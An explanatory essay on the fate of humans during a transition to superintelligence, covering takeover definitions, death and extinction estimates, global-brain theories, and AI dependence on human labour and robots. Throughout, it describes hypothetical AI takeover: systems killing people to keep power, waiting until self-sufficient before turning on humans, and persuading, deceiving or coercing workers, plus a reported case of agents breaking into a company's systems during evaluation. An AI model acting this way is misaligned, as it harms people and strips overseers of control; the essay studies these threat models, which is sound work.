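# What would happen to people during the transition to a planet-wide superintelligence

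## What would count as surviving the transition?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet, though several companies are trying. Concerns about losing control of machines are nearly as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised them. The transition is the period from today's AI until a superintelligence holds effectively all power on Earth. Some researchers think it plausible that every human dies in that period. Others expect most people to survive but hold no power, and still others think AI systems will never become capable enough to cause either outcome.

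Public debate often uses one word, "doom", for all the bad outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. If two researchers both put the chance of doom at 20%, one may therefore mean that everyone dies, while the other means that eight billion people carry on with their lives but no longer decide anything important.

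### The basic terms

Most writers define "superintelligence" loosely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does not distinguish it precisely from lesser forms of general AI, because his argument does not depend on where the line falls. The fate of people does not depend much on that line either. It depends more on what AI systems can do without human help and against human resistance than on how intelligent they are.

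An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Misalignment can also happen when a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

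A panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly distinguished misalignment from incompetence in September 2026, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026). A system that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance will usually improve as it becomes more competent, but one whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions may get worse, because better planning makes it better at reaching that goal.

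The definition of AI takeover that matters most for what follows comes from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all the power of civilisations that began on Earth. The systems must be acting egregiously against their developers' intentions, with no other group of people controlling them. Greenblatt excludes power that AI systems buy from people in deals that the AI side largely keeps, and worlds in which digital successors of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. The definition therefore doesn't cover a dictator who rules the planet through an obedient superintelligence, or a population that knowingly sells its influence and receives the agreed price. Most people might be just as powerless in those worlds, but Greenblatt's estimates do not include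 them.

Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to shape their future, whether or not they stay alive. A takeover would disempower people by force or deceit, but it could also happen quietly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions and important functions that their own control erodes.

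Definitions of "loss of control" vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, applies it to any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An episode that lasts a weekend could meet the panel's definition but would fall well short of the Safety Report's. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found that some include failures that already occur in current systems, while others apply only to highly advanced or superintelligent AI. It proposed three grades instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Lasting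 loss of control matters most for the fate of humanity, though a brief episode could still kill people.

### Three stages

In the first stage of the transition, AI systems still need people. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) offers a test for when that dependence ends. AI systems are self-sufficient if, after every human died at once, they could use their chips, power plants, factories and robots to go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. Until then, killing everyone would also end the AI systems. The test depends on what people have actually handed over as well as on what the systems could do. An AI system might be able to run a power grid through robots, but if human crews still do the work and the robots do not exist, the grid would fail soon after the crews died, unless the system found a way around the problem. Cotra expects a period in which machines do most of the work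 and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining workers are.

The second stage begins when AI systems no longer need people but people could still oppose them. People might have armies, rival AI systems on their side, or access to the buildings where the computers run. This stage can continue after a takeover. Greenblatt considers an AI system that has seized power without total dominance, so that humans remain at least a slight threat, and notes that it might raise its odds of staying in power by killing most people.

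In the third stage, nobody can oppose the AI systems, whether by strikes, sabotage or war. People's survival then depends on the AI systems' goals or on some other party that has something to offer those systems.

The stages might not happen in this order, because people could lose the ability to stop AI systems before those systems stop needing people. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while they still depended on humans for key physical tasks. In a conversation published as Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes what that might look like. An AI model makes all the high-level decisions for a society, and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. Everyone is alive and employed but has completely lost control. Lee thinks such a society would be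 possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace the people in it, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

AI is in the first stage in late 2026. Cotra wrote in January that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities they would need to survive and grow without humans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems showed early signs of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, reliably failed at longer tasks. Models could not dependably complete key steps of copying themselves to new hardware, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. Later evidence is less comforting. The February report said the length of tasks that agents can handle had doubled every seven months since 2019. In July, the UN's Independent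 International Scientific Panel on AI put the doubling time for task complexity at four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). In September the panel examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while under evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. People stopped the agents, but the panel warned against taking much comfort from that. It did not predict severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

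### Four outcomes

The table sets out the outcomes that "doom" runs together, with the way Greenblatt's definitions sort them.

| Outcome | What happens to people | How Greenblatt counts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control with everyone alive | They live on but no longer steer their future | No deaths |
| Many deaths | A large share die and the survivors carry on | Deaths, but not extinction |
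| Extinction | Every human dies | Extinction, if the takeover causes it within 300 years |
| Survival in a form people would reject | Bodies or digital copies persist in a condition their owners would not have chosen | Death in some cases, in others a fate that may be as bad |

The definitions matter most in the last row, because Greenblatt defines death by what happens to the person rather than the body. An upload, for example, is a working digital copy of a person's brain. If the person consents to it, or would be fine with it on reflection, he doesn't count it as a death, even if the body is gone. He does count it as a death if the person would not be fine with it on reflection, including when they object because of what happens to the copy afterwards.

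Greenblatt treats changes to a living brain in much the same way. His example is an AI system that rewires everyone's brain so that they highly approve of the AI. He counts a change of this kind as death if the person did not give informed consent and either would have considered the change as bad as dying or became an extremely different person, with wildly different preferences and different behaviour to match.

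The test that distinguishes the consensual upload from the forced rewriting is whether the person would have accepted the result. By this test, a planet of people forcibly rewritten to be content would not count as a success. But it is hard to check what a person would have said on reflection, especially after an AI system has rewritten their mind. The test also assumes that a digital copy can be the same person as the original, which philosophers dispute. Anyone who rejects that assumption should count every upload that destroys the brain as a death, and will get a higher toll than Greenblatt from the same events.

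Greenblatt uses "extinction" to mean that every human in the universe is dead, in his sense of the word, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not argue for 300 years specifically. Some limit is useful because nearly anything could end a species over a long enough time, and it would be impossible to trace the extinction back to the takeover. His limit covers a captive population that dwindles over several generations, but not one that lasts a thousand years and then dies out. He does not count humans whom an AI system might simulate or create later if they do not really come from people living now. He also does not call it extinction if people who could have persisted make a well-informed decision to cease to exist or to modify themselves into very inhuman beings.

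Under these rules, it might be true that nobody has died in a world with no living human bodies, or that humanity is extinct in a world with eight billion healthy ones. Since the question here is the fate of biological humans, it helps to count both how many bodies are alive and how many people would recognise what has become of them as survival. Both counts would include a person held in permanent captivity with an intact mind, though Greenblatt accepts that some fates other than death are as bad or worse.

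### People now alive and the human species

What happens to the people alive today can differ from what happens to humanity. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal perspective, which also considers all the generations that might come to exist. His paper adopts the first and leaves the second for later work.

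On the person-affecting view, doing nothing is deadly too. Bostrom notes that without superintelligence 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate a ten-year delay would see about 620 million deaths. He supposes that the average person now has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence which went well would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. That rate is roughly 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching a superintelligence at once carries a probability x of killing everybody immediately, then the launch lengthens the average life whenever

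(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research improves the odds, waiting is often better, though usually for a few years at most. The threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, so that they had 60 instead of 40, the same formula would give a threshold of about 33%.

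The formula also doesn't distinguish a risk of extinction from the certain death of most people. If there is a 96% chance that everyone dies, each person alive today faces the same odds as if 96 in every 100 people, chosen at random, were certain to die. The average is 56 years of life in both cases, so both are acceptable under Bostrom's simple model. But in the second case more than 300 million people survive and can have descendants, while in the first humanity most likely ends. Someone who cares mainly about the long future will fear extinction far more than mass death, while someone thinking of their own children may see little difference between them.

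Humanity could outlast everyone now alive, or die out without anyone being killed. An AI system might preserve a few thousand humans, or raise new ones from stored cells, after everyone now alive had died. Or it might let every living person reach old age in comfort but prevent any more births, which would end the species. Deaths and extinction therefore need separate estimates. If AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

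### Five considerations

Writers who ask whether AI systems would keep or discard people consider five factors. The first is whether AI systems still gain anything from human labour or knowledge. The second is whether living people could take power back, or at least get in the way. The third is how much time, material and energy AI systems would give up by sparing people or the planet they need. The fourth is whether an AI system's goals give any weight to human survival, however small and for whatever reason. The fifth is whether some other party that wants people kept alive, such as an alien civilisation the AI system might one day meet, would reward it for sparing them or penalise it for not doing so.

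## Would people be outside the superintelligence or part of it?

All five considerations assume that people and the superintelligence are separate parties, and that one will decide what to do with the other. Some researchers reject this assumption and expect a planet-wide intelligence made of people and machines, working through the networks that link them. Such a superintelligence would seem to have much less reason to discard people, since they would be part of it.

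### The global brain

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, much of which seems to date from around 2000, defines the global brain as the intelligent network that all people form with their computers and communication links. No person, organisation or computer controls it.

People have compared societies to living bodies since the ancient Greeks. In the 20th century, the palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote of a "noosphere", a thinking layer around the Earth, and the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a single body of knowledge that anyone could consult. Peter Russell seems to have been the first to use the term "global brain", in 1983. When the internet arrived, researchers began to treat a global brain as something they could build. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics (the study of how systems steer themselves towards goals), founded the Global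 Brain Group with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in 1996. In 2012 he became director of a new Global Brain Institute, according to PESA Agora.

Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, agrees that technology will bring an explosion of intelligence, but he expects it to be spread across all people and their machines rather than contained in a single AI system. In *The Global Brain*, he models this as a network of agents, both people and devices, that pass "challenges" (problems, questions or opportunities) to one another. When an agent benefits from a challenge, the link that delivered it grows stronger, and similar challenges become more likely to take the same route. Suppose a doctor sends a puzzling scan to three colleagues and a computer program, and only one of the colleagues makes sense of it. The doctor will try that colleague first next time. Over billions of such exchanges, problems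 come to reach the people or machines that can solve them, though nobody has planned the routes.

Agents can also coordinate without sending each other messages. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, Heylighen gives the example of termites. Each termite drops scented mud where the smell of mud is already strongest, and together they build a tall mound with none of them in charge. Wikipedia works similarly, because each edit prompts someone else to correct or add to it.

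Heylighen thinks that within a few decades this network will have practical versions of four attributes that people usually ascribe to God. It will know everything needed to solve our problems (omniscience), be available anywhere at any time (omnipresence), provide any product or service at negligible cost (omnipotence) and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number (omnibenevolence). According to HuffPost (2014), he expected AI and online courses to supply the knowledge, sensors and wearable computers to make the network available everywhere, and robots and 3D printers to provide the goods.

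Benevolence has no such technology behind it, and HuffPost's summary concedes that it is the hardest of the four to justify. The case for it rests on a trend in which people become less violent and less competitive as they become richer, better educated and more familiar with other cultures. Principia Cybernetica Web adds that a free flow of information makes it harder for authoritarian regimes to plan a war, and that a more efficient economy leaves less to fight over. But all of this concerns how people treat each other, so it is little evidence of how the machines in the network would treat them, unless the machines take their aims from people.

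### Four dangers on the way

Heylighen calls his scenario fundamentally optimistic, but he expects serious disturbances before it comes about. He names four main dangers and warns that nobody can predict their precise impact because small causes can have very large effects in such a system.

Cascading failures happen when the parts of a system are so connected that a fault in one can bring down its neighbours, and then theirs. If a power station fails, its load shifts to the stations around it. If they fail too, the blackout can spread to water pumps, payment systems and the phone masts that repair crews rely on. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, links this instability to falling friction. Goods, money and information now move around the world with fewer obstacles, which makes society more productive, but those obstacles also used to slow the spread of problems. Of the four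 dangers, this one could kill people most directly. People who get their food, water and medicine through a network could die when it fails, even if nobody meant them harm.

Heylighen uses the term "psychological parasites" for things that spread from mind to mind and make people lose touch with reality. *The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2024) describes two conditions that help them spread: people receive more information than they can make sense of, and simplified, emotional or false messages travel more easily than careful ones. Social media is one example. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) explains that platforms make more money the longer users stay, so they show people a rapid stream of emotional material. This tends to strengthen users' existing beliefs and their hostility to other groups, and their reactions help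 determine what they see next. Chatbots may make the problem worse. Companies train them partly on feedback from users, who tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so a chatbot can confirm a false belief in private, where nobody else can object.

People could also lose abilities if the network does their work and they fall into what Heylighen calls an unnatural, passive lifestyle. Schneider notes the worry that people who leave creative and analytical tasks to AI will use and develop those abilities less. In 2007 Heylighen compared human society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live alone as well as together. This independence gives people something to fall back on if the network breaks down or drops them, but they would lose much of that protection if hardly anyone remembered how to grow food or mend a pump.

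The remaining danger is a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast. Heylighen and colleagues write that people in a crisis tend to retreat into tribalism and long for earlier times. A country might, for instance, ban the new technology or cut itself off from the network. Principia Cybernetica Web predicts that such a split would not last, and points to the Cold War, when the less successful bloc fell further behind and came under pressure to open up. This seems plausible, but it also means that people would join the network because staying out would leave them too far behind, whether or not joining was good for them. Anyone who doubts that the network will be benevolent might well see a backlash as a safeguard.

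Heylighen believes that precautions, including a "global immune system", could prevent the greatest risks. The term comes from his comparison of society with an organism. An immune system recognises and expels whatever breaks the body's rules, including the body's own cells when they become cancerous. Heylighen writes that the police, the courts and the army do this for a society, both against outside threats such as foreign enemies and against "internal renegades" such as criminals and terrorists. He predicted that computer networks would get an immune system too. A global version would presumably detect a failing power grid or a new virus and isolate it before the damage spread.

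It would also need some way to tell a dangerous person from a merely awkward one. Principia Cybernetica Web expects the network to tolerate people who stay outside it and ignore its rules, as long as they do not harm or endanger those inside. Depending on who defines harm, people who took part in a backlash might be classed as renegades, and the system that protects everyone else would then be a threat to them.

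### Does such an intelligence already exist?

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things no individual can. He sees AI as another way to map and extend human relationships. He described how Japanese factories after the Second World War gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own step. He also praised Polis, a tool used in Taiwan that shows people which cluster of opinion a post belongs to and what apparently opposed clusters have in common.

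Weyl therefore warns engineers that digital systems become dangerous when developers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable. That may be good design advice, but his examples offer limited reassurance about people's survival. A car company can do far more than any of its workers, yet no company has ever been able to do without people. We therefore can't infer from the history of collective intelligence how such a system would behave once it could do without them. Companies also routinely dismiss individual workers and carry on without them.

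Schneider agrees that people are becoming parts of something larger, but she is much less optimistic about it. She calls older writers on the global brain utopian because they did not anticipate misaligned AI, cybersecurity threats or social media bubbles. Her argument starts from AI systems that already outperform people in some respects but have serious deficits in others. Companies have strong reasons to link these systems with their search engines, maps, email and apps. She expects at least one such combination to become a global brain within five to ten years, if it has not done so already. People belong to it as "d-nodes", parts that send information to the system and receive information from it. A phone and a social media account are enough to make someone a d-node, without a brain implant.

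Schneider distinguishes a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, from an autonomous one that has developed its own goals. A leashed one could serve a surveillance state. An autonomous one raises what she and Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. Each company tests and corrects its own product, but new behaviour may emerge when rival companies' products interact. Schneider compares testing a single chatbot to studying one bird to explain how a flock moves. No company or government has the authority to control all the interacting products. Users, and even specialists, may not be able to tell where the system they have joined begins and ends, because a single app can feed several networks at once.

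This weakens Principia Cybernetica Web's assurance that the global brain cannot escape human control because it would cease to exist if people stopped using it. People would have to stop together. Schneider gives the example of a worker who objects to Google Docs but has to use it because the office edits its documents there. She also points out that parts usually lose freedom when they combine into a more capable whole, as cells did when they formed animals. Heylighen expects people to gain freedom, and compares the network's rules to traffic laws, which forbid a few things but make it much easier to get around. Schneider does not think a bad outcome is inevitable, and the same network might protect people from natural disasters and biological threats.

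Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, is closer to Heylighen. He argues that Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about the dangers of AI, show that catastrophe is possible but often write as if they had shown it to be likely. He thinks they picture every superintelligence as a machine that maximises a fixed reward, and mistake the faults of that design for faults of AI in general. He prefers the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, which develops and outgrows itself in close contact with a changing environment. Such a system might never sacrifice everything to one foolish goal, but it might still outgrow the people in it. Goertzel agrees with Bostrom that AI systems will eventually differ from us as much as we differ from a mouse or a bacterium.

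### What would keep people in the network?

Being part of the superintelligence would not by itself protect people. In Heylighen's model, the network strengthens useful connections while "getting rid of unproductive ones". A person who does something better or more cheaply than the alternatives keeps their connections. Once a machine does it better, the same process that made the network intelligent will shift the work to the machine.

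A superintelligence could also keep a person because it values their existence. Suppose, for illustration, that someone does work worth 100 units and needs 60 units of resources to live, while a machine does the same work using 10. Replacing the person would save 50 units, so a system that cared only about output would do it. The system would keep the person if it also valued their existence at more than 50 units. If the machine improved further, that threshold would rise, but never above 60, because the system could always give the machine the job and support the person without work. Being part of the superintelligence therefore protects people if they contribute enough, or if the system values their existence at least as much as the resources needed to keep them.

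A person could lose their connection to the network and still survive. Hermits have lived at the edge of society for most of history, and Principia Cybernetica Web mentions them as a model for people who stay outside the network. But a hermit needs land, water and food that nobody else has taken.

Defenders of the global brain reply that people will go on contributing. Cui and Yasseri (2024) argue in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* that people and AI have complementary abilities and can together do more than either could alone. Principia Cybernetica Web goes further, claiming that "something plus brain" will always be greater than the something by itself, and that throwing away the human brain would be "anti-evolutionary" because evolution builds on what already works. "Always" is hard to defend, because a human brain takes resources and time, and a network that had to wait for it could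 do worse than one that didn't. Evolution also discards things that once worked, such as the eyes of cave fish. A better argument is that the network depends on variety, because many different minds solve problems that identical ones would miss. That would protect people as long as AI systems could not supply enough variety of their own.

The defenders' best reply is that people would still be the network's users even if they were replaced as workers. Principia Cybernetica Web compares the global brain to a market, which exists to satisfy people's demand. The network would likewise get its goals from all its users, and would try to find early jazz for one of them and baroque music for another. Without people, it would have nothing to do and no way to tell a useful connection from a useless one.

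This reply works if connections grow stronger only when humans benefit. But Heylighen's model counts devices as agents too, and a link grows stronger when any agent benefits. This made little difference when the devices were web servers with no aims of their own. If they were AI systems pursuing goals, as in Schneider's autonomous global brain, the network could go on solving problems for them even if no people were left. The comparison with a market has a similar weakness, because markets respond to people who can pay. If AI systems came to own most of the wealth, a market could run smoothly while supplying very little to humans. Principia Cybernetica Web accepts that markets need rules to correct their side effects, and proposes an international body that would represent all users and change the network's rules when necessary. Such a body could protect people who had nothing left to sell,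 as long as it could still control the network.

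## How long would AI systems need people?

In 2026 people can still sell their labour because no AI system can run for long without it. AI models run on chips in data centres, which need a constant supply of electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, compares this upkeep to how a living body repairs itself. Without people, AI systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings just to avoid shutting down. To keep copying themselves, they would eventually also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light.

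### What keeps a data centre running

| Supply | What machines do | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Generate power and balance the grid | Repair plants and lines, deliver fuel |
| Cooling | Move water or air past the chips | Fix leaks, replace pumps and filters |
| Servers | Run the AI models and report faults | Swap failed parts, reconnect cables |
| New chips | Carry out most routine steps in a chip factory | Adjust and repair the machines |
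| Spare parts | Weld, cut and place parts along fixed paths | Load parts, assemble awkward products, repair the robots |
| Mining | Dig, crush and carry ore | Operate and repair equipment at each mine |
| Transport | Move goods around warehouses, drive some vehicles | Drive most lorries, load and unload, repair roads and ports |

Some of these supplies matter much sooner than others. A data centre that loses its power supply stops when its backup generators run out of fuel, or at once if it has none. If the cooling fails, the chips must shut down within minutes to avoid damage. But a data centre could run for years without new chips, though its old ones would gradually fail. In the short run, AI systems therefore depend more on the crews who repair power lines and deliver fuel than on chip designers.

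People can remain essential even when machines do nearly all the work. In his conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest, because a simple robot and a human helper often cost less than a robot that can do everything. As they discuss, the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If AI systems need a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would reduce its output to zero. Farm machinery has made farming far more productive, but it would sit idle without people. She guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people.

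AI systems would also need to know what the workers know. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Even if she is right, an AI system that killed the specialists before learning from them would make it much harder for itself to run the factories.

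### Why AI systems would have to wait

If an AI system killed everyone in 2026, power stations would run out of fuel or develop faults, the grid would fail, and the data centres would go down with nobody to restart them. A system that has to keep running to achieve its goals therefore has a strong reason to keep people alive, even if it doesn't care about them.

AI systems' need for workers would protect only some people. Even if they needed 80 million workers, that would be about 1% of the world's population. The workers would need food, housing and medical care, so the AI systems would have to keep some farmers, builders and doctors too. But young children, retired people and whole countries outside the supply chain might get no protection. Workers would also lose this protection if the AI systems could achieve their goals without surviving, or wrongly believed they no longer needed people.

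An AI system could wait until it no longer needed people. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock describes a hypothetical superintelligence that lets people serve it for a century while they build robots to do everything people do now, and then turns against them. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but it illustrates how people could remove their own protection by doing ordinary, useful work.

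AI systems might not need people for long. In January 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and probably would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about why humanoid robots aren't more useful already. Cotra suspects that they mainly lack good enough minds, which better AI could supply. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can heal, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would cost too much to run.

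Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to replace human manual labor, but thinks a technology like this could take decades to develop.

### From directed workers to robot factories

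*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three phases in which physical production might speed up. First, AI systems direct human workers, giving inexperienced people expert advice at every step, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories, so that the whole system copies itself about once a year using current physical technology. Finally, nanotechnology, which builds things with extremely small machines, might allow copying in days or weeks. This last figure is the most speculative. Bacteria show that small things can copy themselves quickly, but nobody has built a machine that does this and also makes useful products.

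The annual doubling has more support. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelworks needs machinery, for example, and a machinery factory needs steel. Binder combines these tables with data on each industry's equipment to calculate how long the industries would take to duplicate themselves if robots and chips did all the work and all output went into expansion. He gets roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, the doubling time would be 20 months.

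A fully automated economy could grow much faster than today's because it could manufacture the workers needed to staff each new factory. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of labour costing $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. His calculation assumes no new inventions, and he thinks production methods designed for robots would make growth faster still.

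The first doubling would take several years, because the world makes few robots and too few of the tools needed to build more. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again. During this boom, factories might employ more people than before, so human labour could be especially valuable to AI systems just before they stopped needing it.

Lee doubts that things would move this quickly, because machines that work well can still take years to spread. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots were already delivering lunches at a university. He thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but they still aren't, and Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread. Binder replies that such delays would only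 postpone an industrial explosion. Regulation might also hold it back, though he thinks some country would eventually accept the robots for the wealth and power they would bring.

Binder's answer to the problem of leftover tasks matters more for people's survival. He argues that if machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people they replaced could all move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good argument that growth could be fast, but it also means AI systems could run an economy many times larger than today's and still need people. Fast industrial growth therefore wouldn't be enough to show that people had become dispensable.

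### Robots in 2026

Robot production is growing quickly from a very low level. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). These figures are approximate. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000 for the first half of 2026, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000 in the same period.

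Few of these robots do work that AI systems would need to survive. Counterpoint Research, the market research firm that counted the 22,000, found that over 60% went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing and logistics. That is only about 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses, many of them in trials.

Robots' reliability varies widely with the task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026) reported that robots in some warehouses could pick up varied objects more than 99% of the time, though warehouse owners can arrange the building around the robot. On a set of harder tasks that included using a key, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time. A humanoid robot from Figure sorted parcels for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but took about four times as long as a person.

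A robot that gets each step of a repair right 95% of the time can still be too unreliable for maintenance. If the repair has 20 steps and the robot can't correct mistakes, it will complete the repair only about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 98% of the time.

Data centres also contain many cables in awkward places. Rivière and Denain found that robots could plug rigid connectors into easy-to-reach ports, and that the battery maker CATL claimed 99% reliability with flexible cables on its production line. But no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a cramped computer case. Few developers had shown that a robot trained on one set of objects could handle new ones. Repairs depend on this ability because faults rarely happen in the same place twice. Industry executives told Fortune (2026) that backflips were a misleading sign of progress, and that opening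 a door or climbing stairs was a better test.

If robots did become capable enough, manufacturers would still need time to build them in large numbers. Denain and Rivière found that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Among parts, precision gears, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, limit production most. Current gear production is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Those estimates assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion.

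Such growth has happened before for a single product. Denain and Rivière report that US production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. But the US did this partly by converting car factories, while the rest of the economy supplied materials and power. A self-sufficient AI economy would have to expand its mines and power stations too.

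### From 100,000 robots to a billion

Suppose that at the start of 2030 there are 100,000 robots that can do most human physical work, and that their number doubles every year. Reaching a billion, which is 10,000 times as many, would take slightly more than 13 years.

| Doubling time | Time to reach one billion | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 6.6 years | Mid-2036 |
| 1 year | 13.3 years | Early 2043 |
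| 3 years | 40 years | Around the end of 2069 |

The starting number of robots matters less than the growth rate. With a million robots in 2030 instead of 100,000, the billionth robot would arrive about three years earlier if the number doubled annually. Starting from 100,000, a doubling time of three years instead of one would delay it by more than 26 years. Breakdowns could slow growth considerably. If every robot wore out after a year, factories would have to build 200,000 robots in the first year, instead of 100,000, to double the initial 100,000.

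A billion robots working around the clock at human speed would do as much work as about four billion people on 40-hour weeks. If they worked at a quarter of human speed, as Figure's parcel-sorting robot did, they would replace only about a billion people. Even then, AI systems might need the few people who could do what the robots couldn't.

### People as directed labour

People might still be useful after AI systems can survive without them. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the point at which machines can just barely do all of a sector's work "adequacy", and the point at which removing people would increase output "supremacy". Computers have already reached supremacy in chess. Between adequacy and supremacy, people still add to output, though production could continue without them. At supremacy, their work is no longer worth the cost of their food and the trouble of dealing with them.

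During that period, AI systems might direct people through cameras and earpieces, as Cotra and Lee imagine. AI systems could get the work done by paying people, persuading them or forcing them. Payment would probably be best for the workers, because they could refuse a bad offer or ask for more. A technician who knew how to repair a rare machine might negotiate high pay, at least until a robot could do the repair. But payment protects people only if the AI systems keep their promises and the money still buys food and housing. It would do little for anyone whose labour the AI systems did not need, so wages would matter even to people who survived a takeover.

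Persuasion could leave people content while they worked against their own interests. Stock imagines an AI system that convinces people to build power stations, chip factories and surveillance networks, and lets them think it was their own idea. Stock remarks that people are already doing this. But companies also build data centres for profit and customers choose to use them, so the construction isn't evidence of manipulation. The harm would depend on what the AI system concealed, because workers deceived about the purpose of a robot they were building couldn't ask what would happen once it worked.

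Coercion would be the worst for people's welfare. An AI system that used force would have to keep workers alive and fit enough to work, but not free, comfortable or with their families. Force could also backfire on the AI system, because frightened people might hide what they know or damage equipment, and guarding tens of millions of them would take a lot of resources. Force would become easier as the number of essential workers fell. Cotra and Lee discuss this danger, and Cotra notes that once AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain a takeover.

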